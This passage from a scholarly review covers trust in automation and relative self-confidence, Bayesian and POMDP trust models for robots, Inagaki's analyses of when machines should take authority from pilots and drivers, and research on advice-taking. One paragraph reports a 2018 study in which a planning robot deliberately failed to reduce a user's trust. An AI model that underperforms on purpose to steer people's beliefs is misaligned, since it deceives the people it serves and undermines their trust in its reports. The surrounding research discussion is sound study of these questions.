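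See's data cannot test the model's predictions about aids whose performance is hidden. Every trial began in automatic control, so operators could always observe how well the automation was working before they took over. Only their own manual performance was sometimes hidden. The model also requires the true capabilities of the operator and the automation as inputs. Gao and Lee took these values from the fault schedule, and they acknowledge that a single number for capability would be hard to estimate for a complex system.

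(Anyone who rebuilds the model will find that two printed values conflict. Gao and Lee give the noise in trust and in self-confidence a variance of 0.1, but their formula for the threshold yields 0.27 only if the variance is 0.01.)

The simulated operators' use of automation followed an S-shaped curve when plotted against trust minus self-confidence, as it did in Lee and Moray's experiments. A logistic function accounted for 97% of the variance. Such a curve can therefore arise even when operators switch abruptly at a threshold, if the evidence is noisy, so it does not show that individuals choose by a graded probability.

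### Inferring trust from a takeover

Gao and Lee start from capability and predict what people will do. Engineers who want a robot to allow for its user's trust have to reason in the opposite direction, from behavior to trust, because the robot can detect a takeover but not how much the user trusts it. They can do this with Bayes' rule. Suppose there is a 0.7 probability that a user's trust is high, and that users take over in 10% of cases when their trust is high and 60% when it is low. After a takeover, the probability that trust is high drops to 0.07/(0.07 + 0.18), or 0.28. OPTIMo, Xu and Dudek's 2015 model, estimates trust in this general way while a person and a robot work together, using a dynamic Bayesian network to link the probabilities from one moment to the next.

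A robot also has to choose its next action without knowing how much the user trusts it. The usual tool is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which specifies how each action changes a hidden state, what observations each state makes likely, and what reward follows. *Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust* (2021) and *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) both use trust as the hidden state and takeovers as evidence of it. The robot's plan can then take into account that a failure now makes a takeover more likely later.

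Such a plan need not maximize trust. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), the robot sometimes failed on purpose so that a user who trusted it too much would trust it less, because this improved the team's performance in the long run. This behavior followed from the model of trust and the reward, without anyone having programmed it.

*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) estimated how often people move between high and low trust. A successful delivery raised low trust to high with a probability of 0.21, so a distrustful person would need almost five successes on average to reach high trust. After a failure, high trust stayed high with a probability of 0.88 if the robot denied responsibility and 0.83 if it gave a detailed explanation. However, denial never repaired low trust, while an explanation did with a probability of 0.1.

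In the delivery model, trust falls further after a person chooses manual control. Gao and Lee's model predicts that trust will rise instead if the aid is hidden and the person's first opinion of it was good, because belief then drifts back up. People whose trust is already falling are more likely to choose manual control, so manual control may not cause the further fall. Researchers could separate these explanations by requiring people to work manually for a long period and asking them to rate their trust throughout.

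### What happens when a model leaves out self-confidence

Neither these planners nor OPTIMo includes self-confidence as a hidden state. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020) models both trust and workload and uses them to decide how much information the aid should show. *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (2024) states that people are more likely to rely on automation when they trust it more than themselves, but models only trust and how absorbed the person is in a second task.

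The omission can lead a planner to misinterpret a takeover. A skilled driver may take over because they trust the car at 0.8 but themselves at 0.95. A planner that treats takeovers as evidence of distrust will lower its estimate of trust and may try to restore trust that the driver never lost. The opposite error, treating reliance as evidence of high trust, could do more harm. If an unskilled user relies on a robot because they have little confidence in themselves, and the robot fails on purpose to reduce apparent overtrust, the user may end up doing the task badly by hand.

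How much the omission matters depends on whether self-confidence changes. Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, had 16 people drive through a simulated city in a car that they could switch to automatic control. The automation never failed, but construction zones made parts of the route harder. The model tracks trust, perceived risk and workload, each with an equation of the same form:

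*T*(*k* + 1) = *aT*(*k*) + *bd*(*k*) + *c*

Here *k* counts seconds, and *d*(*k*) is 1 in a construction zone and 0 elsewhere. Each driver has personal thresholds for trust, perceived risk and workload. The driver uses the automation if trust is above its threshold, risk is below its threshold, or workload is above its threshold, and otherwise takes over. The estimates of *a* for trust were close to 1, so trust changed slowly. If *a* were 0.99, trust would need more than a minute to move halfway to the level where it would settle.

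A personal trust threshold can replace self-confidence as long as self-confidence is constant. A driver with a self-confidence of 0.6 who takes over when trust falls below it behaves exactly like one with a trust threshold of 0.6. If a difficult construction zone also makes drivers doubt their own skill, the threshold should fall with their self-confidence, but the model keeps it fixed. The model includes inertia in the driver's attitudes, but it uses the same threshold for taking over and handing back control, so it lacks the range in which Gao and Lee's operators keep their current mode.

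The model matched the driver's mode more than 80% of the time for 13 of the 16 drivers. For three of those 13, it predicted no change of mode, and two of them never made one, so their perfect scores are uninformative. In a harder test, the model used the first half of a drive to predict the second half for the seven drivers it had described best. Accuracy was above 80% for four of them but only 36%, 41% and 67% for the others. For one driver, the model predicted all three takeovers in the second half after about five minutes of observation. A threshold model can therefore predict when some individuals will switch, but Jeevanandam and Jain could not yet do this reliably for a new driver.

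Two other recent models show how thresholds and lags might differ between situations and people. *MILE* (2025), a method for teaching robots from human corrections, assumes that people intervene only if their own action would be considerably better than the one they expect from the robot. The required difference depends on the effort of intervening and on the stakes, so people step in more readily when a robot may break a glass jar. This resembles relative trust, but the person compares two actions in one situation rather than two general levels of ability, and the model has no separate state for self-confidence.

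*Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) fitted separate models to people who supervised an autonomous robot. It classed 59.2% of them as ambivalent about performance, 32.6% as pessimistic and 8.2% as optimistic. If pessimists lose trust faster than they regain it, a model with a single lag cannot describe both changes. In the earlier example, an operator whose trust closed a tenth of the gap at each step during recovery would keep manual control for 12 steps instead of five.

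*Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026) concerns a self-driving car that repeatedly changes lanes around a human partner. The paper's method models the partner's quickly changing strategy separately from a slowly changing belief, and plans how to influence that belief without losing trust. It does not include self-confidence among its hidden variables, but this matters less here because lane changing requires two parties to coordinate, and neither hands a task to the other.

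### Trust and self-confidence as two hidden states

Few models include both trust and self-confidence. Williams, Yuh and Jain (2023), in *A Computational Model of Coupled Human Trust and Self-confidence Dynamics*, list 23 earlier models of one or the other but cite only three as capturing the relation between them, including those of Lee and Moray and of Gao and Lee. In their own model, trust and self-confidence are hidden states that can each be high or low. The present levels of both affect the next level of each and the probability that the person relies on the aid. Williams, Yuh and Jain do not assume that people act on the difference between trust and self-confidence.

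Gao and Lee update trust and self-confidence separately, but *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* argues that the two are probably not independent, because self-confidence is closely associated with ability. Data that Williams and colleagues collected from 340 people support this. Participants used a computer mouse to steer a penguin past obstacles over ten trials, and chose before each trial whether to switch on an assistant that strengthened or weakened their mouse movements. Other things being equal, people who rated their self-confidence 10 points higher on a 100-point scale rated their trust about 3.4 points higher.

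Among people with low trust, those with low self-confidence were 12% more likely to use the assistant than those with high self-confidence, as the comparison predicts. But people with high trust and high self-confidence also used it often. Williams and colleagues had expected them to use it less, and concluded that the difference between the two ratings may not predict reliance when both are high or both are low.

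The finding is weaker evidence against the comparison than it seems. "High" meant above the median for that rating, so many people in this group may still have trusted the assistant more than themselves. They also gave their ratings after each trial, and people who had just used the assistant rated their trust about 29 points higher, other things being equal, so some of that trust may have resulted from using it. Most importantly, the assistant never took control away from the player, so someone who steered well could still benefit from its help, whereas a pump operator has to choose between automatic and manual control.

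## Time-critical faults and who should have authority

In the worked example of Gao and Lee's model, the operator comes to trust themselves more than the aid at step 2 but takes over only at step 4. The delay does little harm if the plant can run safely until then, but if the fault causes damage at step 3, the operator makes the right choice too late. Neville Moray studied such cases in the late 1990s with Toshiyuki Inagaki and Makoto Itoh in Japan. They wanted to know whether a machine should take control by itself when time is short, and how that would affect people's trust in it.

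Lee and Moray's rule describes how operators choose between manual and automatic control by comparing their trust in the automation with their confidence in themselves. It does not address whether designers should leave them that choice. Operators may be right that they run the plant better than the automation does, but still be too slow to save it when a fault is time-critical.

### Trust in a machine that acts without permission

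For such cases, Inagaki proposes situation-adaptive autonomy. *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines* (Inagaki, 2005) says that under this approach the person and the machine trade final authority as the situation requires when safety is at stake. One example is a system that keeps combat aircraft from hitting the ground. It first warns the pilot to pull up. If the pilot pulls up hard, it does nothing more, but if the pilot does not respond, it takes control and pulls up. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the system moves from level 4, where the machine only makes a suggestion, to level 6, where it acts unless the person stops it in time.

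People may not accept such a machine, even if it would make them safer. In *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety*, Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999) had people rate their trust in a system that could change its own level of automation and make decisions itself under time pressure. Trust was high when the system was reliable and low when it was not. Itoh and colleagues analysed the ratings with a first-order lag model, in which trust depends on its previous level and on what has just happened. Trust fell when the system made an error, and also when a person disagreed with it and it was right.

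Disagreements of this kind can be common when the machine is accurate. Suppose there are two possible diagnoses, the machine is right 95% of the time and the person 80%, and their errors are independent. In 100 cases they will disagree 23 times on average, and the machine will be right in 19 of those. If every disagreement lowers trust in the machine, more than four in five of those losses are undeserved. Seeing the outcome may not restore the lost trust either. After a machine shuts down a plant to prevent an accident, the operator sees only that no accident happened, and would have seen the same after a false alarm.

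Itoh and colleagues also examined trust when the automation carried out safety actions without letting people intervene. Trust did not decline if the automation was 100% reliable, but people tended to lower their ratings if it was highly but not entirely reliable. The second result matters more in practice because no real safety system is perfect. Errors lower trust in any case, so this result doesn't establish that people resent a machine that acts without permission. Separating the two effects would require comparing equally reliable automation with and without the chance to intervene. An error may well damage trust more when the operator saw it coming and could not stop it.

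Itoh and colleagues concluded that operators will accept such automation more easily if they understand the situation. The same three researchers had added level 6.5 to the scale for this purpose in 1997. At this level the machine acts immediately, as at level 7, but tells the person what it is about to do. The person cannot veto the action but knows why the plant is suddenly behaving differently.

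In *Adaptive automation, trust, and self-confidence in fault management of time-critical tasks*, Moray, Inagaki and Itoh (2000) studied trust and self-confidence using a simulated plant. Abe and colleagues cite this work for the finding that a machine's reliability is a main influence on people's trust in it. In *Trust and Intelligence for Human-Machine Symbiosis*, Inagaki (2001) concludes from the same work and from his own analysis of aircraft takeoffs that safety requires automation at level 6 or higher. Unlike the finding about reliability, which describes operators, this is a claim about what to build, and it could be true even if every operator disliked the result.

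Operators who have practised by hand and feel sure of themselves may want to keep control of a plant even after its automation has become excellent. When a safety system fails, operators learn little about how well they would have coped by hand, so the system's reliability should affect relative trust mainly by changing their trust in the system rather than their self-confidence. In Jieun Lee's milk plant, for instance, pump faults had no significant effect on self-confidence.

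### What a missed deadline costs

According to *Automation and Human Performance in Aviation* (Parasuraman and Byrne, 2002), Sheridan and Parasuraman compared the expected value of human and automatic control based only on decision accuracy. Inagaki extended their analysis to include the time window after an abnormal event.

Suppose, for example, that an alarm is right 90% of the time, that acting needlessly causes a loss of 10, and that failing to act on a real fault in time causes a loss of 100. A machine that acts on every alarm loses an average of 0.1 × 10, or 1, per alarm. A person who judges every alarm correctly but misses the deadline on a real fault with probability *m* loses an average of 0.9 × *m* × 100, or 90*m*. The machine therefore does better when *m* exceeds about 1.1%, or one real fault in 90, even though it acts on every false alarm.

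More generally, let the alarm be right with probability *p*, let a needless action cost *c* and a missed fault *C*, and let the person mistake a fraction *f* of false alarms for real ones. Automatic action is then better when

*m* > (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)*c* / (*pC*)

The table gives this threshold for a person who recognises every false alarm (*f* = 0) when a missed fault costs 100.

| Alarm is right | Threshold if a needless action costs 10 | Threshold if a needless action costs 100 |
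|---|---|---|
| 99% of the time | 0.1% | 1% |
| 90% of the time | 1.1% | 11% |
| 50% of the time | 10% | Automatic action is never better |
| 10% of the time | 90% | Automatic action is never better |

The case for automatic action is thus strong when alarms are mostly right and needless actions do little harm. There is no such case when false alarms are common and acting on them is as bad as missing a fault. A person's average response time is a poor guide to *m*. If someone's response times are normally distributed around 3 seconds with a standard deviation of 1 second, they will be late more than 1.1% of the time whenever the deadline is shorter than about 5.3 seconds. With a deadline just under 5.3 seconds, they should therefore leave the response to the machine, even though they would have about two seconds to spare on average.

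This person would probably not see it that way. They judge every alarm correctly, whereas the machine is wrong about one in ten, so they have good reason to trust themselves more on accuracy. Researchers who measure self-confidence usually ask people how well they can do a task, not how reliably they can do it within four seconds. Comparing their trust in the machine with their self-confidence can therefore lead this person to the worse option, even if that comparison predicts their choice perfectly.

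Relative trust also affects *m*, because people who doubt an alarm take longer to act on it or don't act at all. Inagaki (1995), in *Situation-Adaptive Responsibility Allocation for Human-Centered Automation*, included operators' distrust of a computerised warning system in a probabilistic analysis of who should be responsible. If an operator in the example dismisses 5% of real alarms, the average loss from those dismissals alone is 4.5 per alarm, four and a half times the loss from automatic action. Designers therefore need to know what operators believe, even though those beliefs don't decide who should have authority.

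The machine can also wait for the person's approval or veto before it acts. If the person judges every alarm correctly when they respond in time, the average losses per alarm, using the original costs, are as follows.

| What the machine does | Loss if the person is too slow 1% of the time | Loss if the person is too slow 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Acts only with approval (level 5) | 0.9 | 9 |
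| Acts unless the person vetoes it (level 6) | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Acts at once (level 7) | 1 | 1 |

A slow person causes a missed fault at level 5 but only a needless action at level 6, and a needless action causes a smaller loss and happens less often. The veto is so attractive here because the example assumes that acting at the last moment works as well as acting at once, and that people never veto a correct action. If they wrongly stopped the machine on 1% of real faults, the loss at level 6 would rise by 0.9, which for the slower person would eliminate its whole advantage over automatic action.

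A nuclear plant simulation by Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki suggests the same. According to Inagaki, it compared levels 5, 6 and 7 for the emergency procedure after a tube ruptures in a steam generator. Level 6 gave the shortest expected time to complete the tasks, and level 7 gave the lowest mental workload, although in 2001 Inagaki had named level 6 as best for both.

### An engine failure on the runway

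Inagaki worked out the argument most fully for an aircraft that loses an engine while accelerating for takeoff. The crew must either continue and make an emergency landing later, or abort and stop on the runway. Under the usual rule, the pilot should abort below a speed called V1 and continue at or above it, because by then there may not be enough runway left to stop. V1 varies with the aircraft's weight, the runway and the weather.

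The rule is simple but hard to follow, because a pilot has only one or two seconds to notice the alert, understand the situation, decide, and pull back the throttles. Inagaki's model calculates the expected loss from each way of assigning the decision once an alert has been issued. It assumes that the alert may be false and that the pilot may misread the situation, since a blown tyre or a bird strike can feel like an engine failure. The pilot may also hesitate, unable to tell whether the alert is right. The loss from a wrong or late decision varies with the circumstances.

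The result depends on the aircraft's speed when the alert comes:

- Far below V1, the pilot should have authority.
- Almost at V1, the computer should have authority if the pilot might hesitate over whether the engine has really failed.
- Between these two regions, the better choice depends on the situation.

Suppose, for illustration, that the aircraft gains 5 knots every second. An alert 50 knots below V1 gives the pilot ten seconds, which is enough time to check the engine instruments and still stop safely. An alert 5 knots below V1 gives the pilot one second. A pilot who spends two seconds on the same check and then aborts starts braking above V1 and may run off the end of the runway. Aborting would have been correct when the alert sounded, but it is wrong by the time the pilot finishes the check.

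Inagaki concluded that designers should neither fully automate the decision nor always leave it to the pilot. He fairly calls this a proof, but it holds only under the model's assumptions about errors, hesitation and losses. Only data about pilots and sensors can establish whether the middle region is very narrow or very wide for a real aircraft.

Part of the difficulty is that an "engine failure" alert means the pilot should abort below V1 but continue above it, so the pilot has to interpret the alert when there is little time. Inagaki found that a pilot could keep authority at all speeds only if the display showed "Go" or "Abort" directly, so that the pilot didn't have to interpret a diagnosis. But when Inagaki, Takae and Moray tested improved displays in experiments, people still decided less accurately than with an arrangement that traded authority between person and machine.

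According to OPSGROUP's *Go/No-Go Why Are We Rejecting Above V1*, fewer than a quarter of high-speed rejected takeoffs involve engine problems, although most simulator training does. Inagaki's model includes other events, but mainly as sources of confusion about the engine. A computer with authority near V1 would also have to recognise events that leave the aircraft unable to fly, because continuing the takeoff could then be fatal.

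### When nobody can tell whether the alarm is right

Inagaki also asked what a pilot should do when there is no time to check whether an alarm is genuine. He compared a trustful policy, which treats the unconfirmed alarm as correct, with a distrustful policy, which treats it as false. He found that the better policy differed among three alarms in the same cockpit, so people who are unsure of themselves should not always defer to the alarm.

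The trustful policy is better for the alarm that warns of approaching ground, because climbing away needlessly costs the airline some money, while continuing to descend may kill everyone on board. The distrustful policy is better for an engine alert during takeoff, because a pilot who hesitates may begin an abort above V1. Airlines already followed both policies. Inagaki thought the trustful policy was not always better for the collision-avoidance system's instruction to climb or descend, since a needless manoeuvre takes the aircraft off its assigned path and may create new conflicts in crowded airspace. He said this case needed more study.

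That analysis had left out how one crew's distrust of the system can endanger another aircraft, as happened in a collision over southern Germany in July 2002. Two airliners on converging paths both carried the system. One crew descended as instructed, but the other descended too, although its system had told it to climb. The two systems coordinate their instructions, so each crew's safety depends on the other crew following its instructions. In 2005 Inagaki cited the accident as a reason why it is so risky to disregard such an instruction or do the opposite.

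People may not respond to alarms in the way that would be best. When the ground warning was introduced in the mid-1970s, it gave so many false alarms that pilots began to ignore it, and some airlines decided not to buy it. Inagaki reports that airlines flying aircraft without the system made up only a few per cent of the world's airlines but had about 30% of the accidents in which a crew unknowingly flew a sound aircraft into the ground or water. Those airlines may also have been less safe in other ways, so the whole difference cannot be attributed to the lack of a warning. The pilots' distrust was a reasonable response to false alarms, but ignoring a real warning is so much worse than obeying a false one that it can be right to obey even an alarm that is usually wrong.

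### Drivers who wait for the warning

A driver may have only a few seconds between a warning and a collision. Inagaki, Furukawa and Itoh (2005), in *Human Interaction with Adaptive Automation*, put 20 students in a driving simulator with cruise control that followed the car in front. The automatic brake could handle gentle slowing but not emergencies, when an alert signalled the driver to brake hard. After three trials without alerts and seven with correct alerts, the system failed to give one.

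The students took 1.62 seconds on average to brake in the last trial without alerts. By the end of the run of correct alerts, they were a third of a second faster, at 1.29 seconds. When the alert failed to come, they took 2.63 seconds, a full second longer than without alerts. Ten of the students had a second missed alert immediately afterwards. Their average fell from 3.25 seconds at the first missed alert to 1.73 seconds at the second, so a failure made them watch the road again.

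This vigilance may not last, since drivers' ratings of the alerts recovered quickly once the alerts worked again, unlike the trust of Abe and colleagues' drivers, who had experienced three trials with errors. Inagaki and colleagues concluded that one cannot count on drivers to stay watchful after a failure, and that cars need a technical backup. The ratings support this only indirectly, because drivers rated whether the alerts were understandable, well timed and useful, and a driver can find an alert useful without depending on it.

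An earlier experiment by Inagaki and Yokoba suggests that depending on a warning slows people down. Drivers used a collision warning that was correct 90% of the times it sounded. Its errors were mainly false alarms in one condition and mainly missed alarms in the other. Drivers who said they had not relied on the warning braked faster after correct alarms than those who had. They were also faster in the condition where most errors were misses, where an alarm was more likely to be genuine. Inagaki infers that they watched the car ahead all the time and used the alarm as confirmation, while the others began to look only when it sounded.

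Inagaki and colleagues describe four ways for the car to respond when the vehicle ahead brakes hard:

| Response | Level of automation |
|---|---|
| Alert the driver and leave the braking to them | 4 |
| Alert the driver and brake if they have not responded within 2 seconds | 6 |
| Alert the driver and brake at the same moment | 6.5 |
| Brake, and inform the driver some seconds later | 7 |

They assume that a driver brakes at 0.5 g and the automatic emergency brake at 0.4 g, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. The driver therefore brakes harder, but only after reacting. Take a car travelling at 15 metres a second, and ignore any gentle braking by the cruise control in the meantime. A driver who reacts after 1.29 seconds stops in about 42 metres. The automatic brake stops the car in 29 metres if it acts at once, and in 59 metres if it first waits two seconds for a driver who never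 responds. The driver would have to react within 0.4 seconds to stop in a shorter distance than the immediate automatic brake.

Waiting for a veto did little harm in the earlier example, but here the car travels 15 metres during every second of waiting. Level 6.5 avoids this delay and, unlike level 7, lets the driver know what is happening. But this comparison covers only real emergencies. If the car brakes hard for no reason, it may be hit from behind, so designers need to know how often the sensor is wrong before they can choose a level.

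To compare these designs, Inagaki and colleagues built a computer simulation in which the driver becomes more relaxed after a series of perfect responses by the cruise control and more alert after a close approach. The simulation assumes that a driver in the most inactive state does not respond to an alert at all, so automatic braking is bound to do better for that driver. How much it would help real drivers depends on how often they reach such a state.

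### Who should have the last word

The opposing view is the principle of human-centred automation, which David Woods and Charles Billings defended in 1989 and 1997. Inagaki summarises it as the view that "the human must be maintained as the final authority over the automation". On the ten-level scale, this rules out everything above level 5. A US National Research Council committee took a similar position on air traffic control. It recommended a high degree of automation for gathering and analysing information but, apart from certain aids then in development, wanted human controllers to make the decisions.

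There are good reasons for the principle. Computers fail because of broken hardware, faulty software or bad data, so an operator whose computer may take control at any moment has to supervise it as well as do their own work. Designers also cannot foresee everything that will happen over a system's lifetime, so operators remain on site to deal with the unexpected. A machine that takes authority in an emergency may be doing so in a situation its designers did not imagine.

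A machine can also work toward the wrong goal. In 1994 the pilot of an Airbus approaching Nagoya accidentally set the autopilot to abandon the landing and climb, then tried to descend without correctly cancelling the command. The autopilot treated the pilot's force on the controls as a disturbance and counteracted it. The pilot pushed harder, and the aircraft eventually stalled and crashed. Giving the autopilot more authority would not have helped, because it was set to climb while the pilot wanted to descend.

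Laboratory results are mixed on whether people or the computer should decide when to switch automation on. Inagaki cites an experiment by Hancock, Arthur and Caird in which people managed resources more efficiently when they could decide for themselves whether to automate a second task. Hilburn and colleagues found a slight disadvantage when the computer made that decision. But Harris and colleagues found that leaving the decision to people could be less beneficial when workload changed abruptly, and that tired people were less likely to switch on automation even when they were supposed to. These results are compatible if people choose well only when they have attention to spare.

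This is close to Inagaki's main reply, which he takes from William Rouse. People most need an aid when they are overloaded, which is when they are least able to instruct it. Anyone with enough time to supervise the aid could probably have done the task without it. Inagaki compares the operator to a manager in a sudden crisis whose capable subordinates refuse to act without orders. Even a good manager can't give orders fast enough, and ends up wishing that people who know what to do would do it without being told.

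The comparison is persuasive when the subordinate is capable, but it assumes that whoever delegates authority knows the subordinate understands the goal, which is partly what is in dispute. A manager knows from long experience which employees understand the organisation's goals. An operator may never have seen the emergency system act, and the Nagoya autopilot, though very capable, acted against the pilots' intentions.

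Inagaki's second reply is that people can approve automatic action in advance. His example is the crash near Cali, where the crew had selected the wrong radio beacon. When the ground warning sounded, the pilot immediately pulled up and applied maximum thrust, but the speed brakes, which the crew had extended to descend faster, were still out. Inagaki argues that the aircraft could have escaped if it had retracted them automatically. Nobody wants maximum thrust and speed brakes at the same time, so automatic retraction would have carried out the pilot's latest decision rather than overruled it.

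Applied consistently, this idea would have favoured the pilot at Nagoya, whose latest wish was to land. It also narrows the dispute considerably, because someone who agrees beforehand that the machine may retract the brakes has exercised authority early rather than lost it. But such consent covers only the situations that people thought of when they gave it. The argument for human authority is still strongest in unforeseen situations, and calculating expected loss cannot rebut it there, because nobody can assign probabilities to events they have not imagined.

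Inagaki insists that researchers cannot settle who should have authority by qualitative argument, and must analyse particular faults, tasks and deadlines. He is right that a designer cannot work out from a general principle what should happen two seconds before V1. But his results support one arrangement over another only if designers should minimise expected loss. Someone who also values people's control over their own safety, or who wants a person to be accountable for the outcome, could accept all his mathematics and still choose level 5, though they would have to say how many additional accidents they would accept in exchange.

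The disagreement continues in aviation. In Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace*, Pritchett criticises designs in which autonomy "grabs the controls" and people become passive overseers. She proposes teams in which people and machines share responsibility and the machine's behaviour is explainable. Her proposal fits well with an announcement at level 6.5 or approval in advance, but it leaves open whose decision should prevail when the team has one second to act and its members disagree.

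Who should have authority may also depend on the operator. Inagaki points out that airline pilots train continually, whereas private drivers may know little about the automation in their cars and have less time to respond. Automatic action could therefore benefit drivers more than pilots, but drivers' advance approval of it means less, because few of them will have studied what they are agreeing to.

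## How much weight people give to advice

When only one party can make a decision, such as whether to abort a takeoff, relative trust affects who makes it. But a forecaster who disagrees with an aid can choose a figure between their own and the aid's, and relative trust then affects how far they move towards the aid's. Psychologists first studied this adjustment with human advisers and later with algorithms.

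### First estimate, advice, final estimate

In the judge–adviser procedure, a person (the judge) makes an estimate, sees an adviser's estimate, and then makes a final one. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, used it to ask students for the dates of historical events. In a sample question, the judge first put the opening of the Suez Canal in 1905, and the adviser put it in 1830. The weight of advice is the fraction of this distance that the judge then moves:

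weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A judge who stays at 1905 gives the advice a weight of 0, one who moves to the midpoint, 1867.5, gives it a weight of 0.5, and one who switches to 1830 gives it a weight of 1. The canal opened in 1869, so the midpoint is only 1.5 years out. Both estimates are more than 35 years out, but in opposite directions, so averaging them cancels most of the error.

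The formula works badly when the advice is close to the first estimate. If the two are the same, it divides by zero. If a judge says 1868, hears 1870 and settles on 1873, the weight is 2.5, although the judge has moved only five years. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) followed the common practice of counting weights above 1 as 1 and weights below 0 as 0. In Yaniv's first experiment, the final estimate lay between the first estimate and the advice in over 95% of cases, so the problem was small there.

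A weight of 0 also doesn't prove that the judge ignored the advice, because the weight measures only how far the estimate moved. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015) reports six experiments in which people were much more likely to keep their first estimate when the advice was close to it. But close advice also raised their confidence in that estimate the most, so they had used it as confirmation.

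### The best weight

Suppose that the person's errors average zero and have standard deviation σₕ, that the aid's errors average zero and have standard deviation σₐ, and that the two are independent. If the final estimate gives the aid weight *w*, the variance of its error is

(1 − *w*)²σₕ² + *w*²σₐ²

This is smallest where its derivative with respect to *w* is zero, which gives

*w* = σₕ² / (σₕ² + σₐ²)

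If the person's estimates have a standard deviation of 10 and the aid's have 5, the best weight for the aid is 100/125, or 0.8. The combined estimate then has a variance of 20 and a standard deviation of 4.47, which is lower than either alone.

| Weight given to the aid | Standard deviation of the final error |
|---|---|
| 0 (keep one's own estimate) | 10.0 |
| 0.3 | 7.2 |
| 0.5 | 5.6 |
| 0.6 | 5.0 |
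| 0.8 | 4.5 |
| 1 (adopt the aid's estimate) | 5.0 |

Choosing the more trusted party is therefore the wrong rule when people can combine opinions, because it allows only the first and last rows. Here, a person who correctly trusts the aid more and adopts its estimate makes an error about 12% larger than with the best weighting. But adopting the aid's estimate is still better than any compromise that gives the aid a weight below 0.6. Someone who knows the aid is better but splits the difference out of politeness or caution would do better to hand over the task. To combine opinions well, people need to know how much more accurate the aid is, not just which party is better.

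*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) applies a similar standard to experiments with AI advice. It compares people's results with those of the best combination of their own predictions and the AI system's, and with those of either alone. Like the weight of advice, this comparison requires knowing what each person predicted before seeing the system's recommendation.

When the two errors have correlation ρ, the best weight becomes

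*w* = (σₕ² − ρσₕσₐ) / (σₕ² + σₐ² − 2ρσₕσₐ)

In the example, a correlation of 0.25 raises the aid's best weight to 0.875 and the final error to 4.8. At 0.5 the best weight is 1, so the person's estimate adds nothing and choosing the better party is the right rule. At higher correlations the best weight exceeds 1. Both parties then tend to err in the same direction, the person by more, so the truth probably lies beyond the advice, on the side away from the person's estimate. Few people would think of moving past the advice, and they would need to know the correlation well to do so safely.

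If the two parties are equally accurate, each should get half the weight whatever the correlation between their errors, but averaging helps less as the correlation rises. Two estimates with a standard deviation of 10 have an average with a standard deviation of 7.1 if they are independent, 8.7 if their correlation is 0.5, and 9.7 if it is 0.9. In one of Yaniv's experiments, the average error fell from 50 to 40 years when the advice came from other students. In another, a computer generated the advice by moving the judge's own first estimate up or down by 15 to 75 years. The error then barely changed, from 65.6 to 63.4 years, because the advice contained no independent information.

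### People stay too close to their first estimate

Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that people give advice less weight than their own opinion, a tendency called egocentric discounting. Participants gave good advice more weight than poor advice but discounted both. Advisers also lost a good reputation more easily than they gained one, much as trust in machines falls faster than it rises.

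Discounting was large in Yaniv's 2004 experiment. Thirty students answered 15 questions, each time with advice drawn at random from 50 earlier answers, and earned a bonus for every final estimate that was more accurate than average. They gave the advice an average weight of 0.27, and 28 of the 30 averaged less than 0.5, even though the advisers were slightly more accurate, with an average error of 50 years compared with the students' 56. People also discount statistical advice. Yaniv cites a forecasting experiment by Lim and O'Connor in which people gave their own forecast about twice the weight of a statistical one. *Seeking advice*, a paper on how people sample opinions, describes underweighting as the most consistent finding of research on how people use advice.

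Yaniv's judges lost surprisingly little accuracy by discounting the advice. Their average error fell by a fifth after they saw it. Yaniv used the true dates to calculate the best weight for each answer, and these weights averaged 0.44, which was 0.17 above the average weight the judges gave. Raising every actual weight by 0.17 would have reduced the remaining error by only 3% to 6%, which was not statistically significant. The loss was small because, under the best-weight formula, a weight of 0.27 achieves three quarters of the improvement that a weight of 0.5 would when the two estimates are independent and equally accurate.

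Giving advice too little weight increases error more when the advice is much better than the person's own estimate. If the person should give an aid a weight of 0.8 but gives it 0.3, their error is 7.2 instead of 4.5. *Context of advice* notes that even a weight of 0.5 is discounting if the adviser is an expert. Several advisers together should also get more weight than one. For example, eight advisers who are as accurate as the person and independent of one another should get a total weight of 8/9. But according to Yaniv (2012), people give two, four or eight advisers about the same total weight.

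An average weight can also hide what people do on each question. In Yaniv's experiment, 58% of the answers gave the advice a weight of about 0.3 or less, 20% gave it about half, and 22% gave it 0.7 or more. Someone who always picked one of the two estimates, and picked the advice 27% of the time, would have the same average as someone who always moved 27% of the way towards the advice. Some of what looks like cautious compromise may therefore be people choosing between their own estimate and the advice on each question. Judges can't have been choosing at random, since random choices between equally good estimates would not have reduced their error.

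### Why advice gets too little weight

Yaniv argues that people discount advice because they know the reasons for their own opinion but not the adviser's. A judge who dates the Suez Canal to 1905 may remember something about steamships and empires, but doesn't know why the adviser said 1830. More knowledgeable people can recall more reasons, so if Yaniv is right, they should discount advice more, and they did. The more accurate half of the judges gave advice a weight of 0.20, compared with 0.33 for the less accurate half.

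The main competing explanation is that people believe they are better than others. Yaniv finds this less convincing, because a self-serving bias does not readily explain why people who know less give advice more weight. But a uniform bias could produce this pattern. The best-weight formula can also be used to find the relative accuracy that would justify a given weight. A weight of 0.20 suits a person whose typical error is 0.5 times the adviser's, and 0.33 suits one whose error is 0.7 times the adviser's. The actual ratios of average error were 0.93 and 1.33, so both groups behaved as if their errors, relative to the advisers', were slightly more than half their true size.

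This calculation is rough, since it assumes unbiased and independent errors and treats an average of many weights as a single policy. But it shows that people can overrate themselves and still respond sensibly to how much they know. The difference between the groups does not favour either explanation. A better test would show judges the adviser's reasons. Judges who discount advice because they cannot see what supports it should then give it more weight, while those who simply think themselves superior should be less affected.

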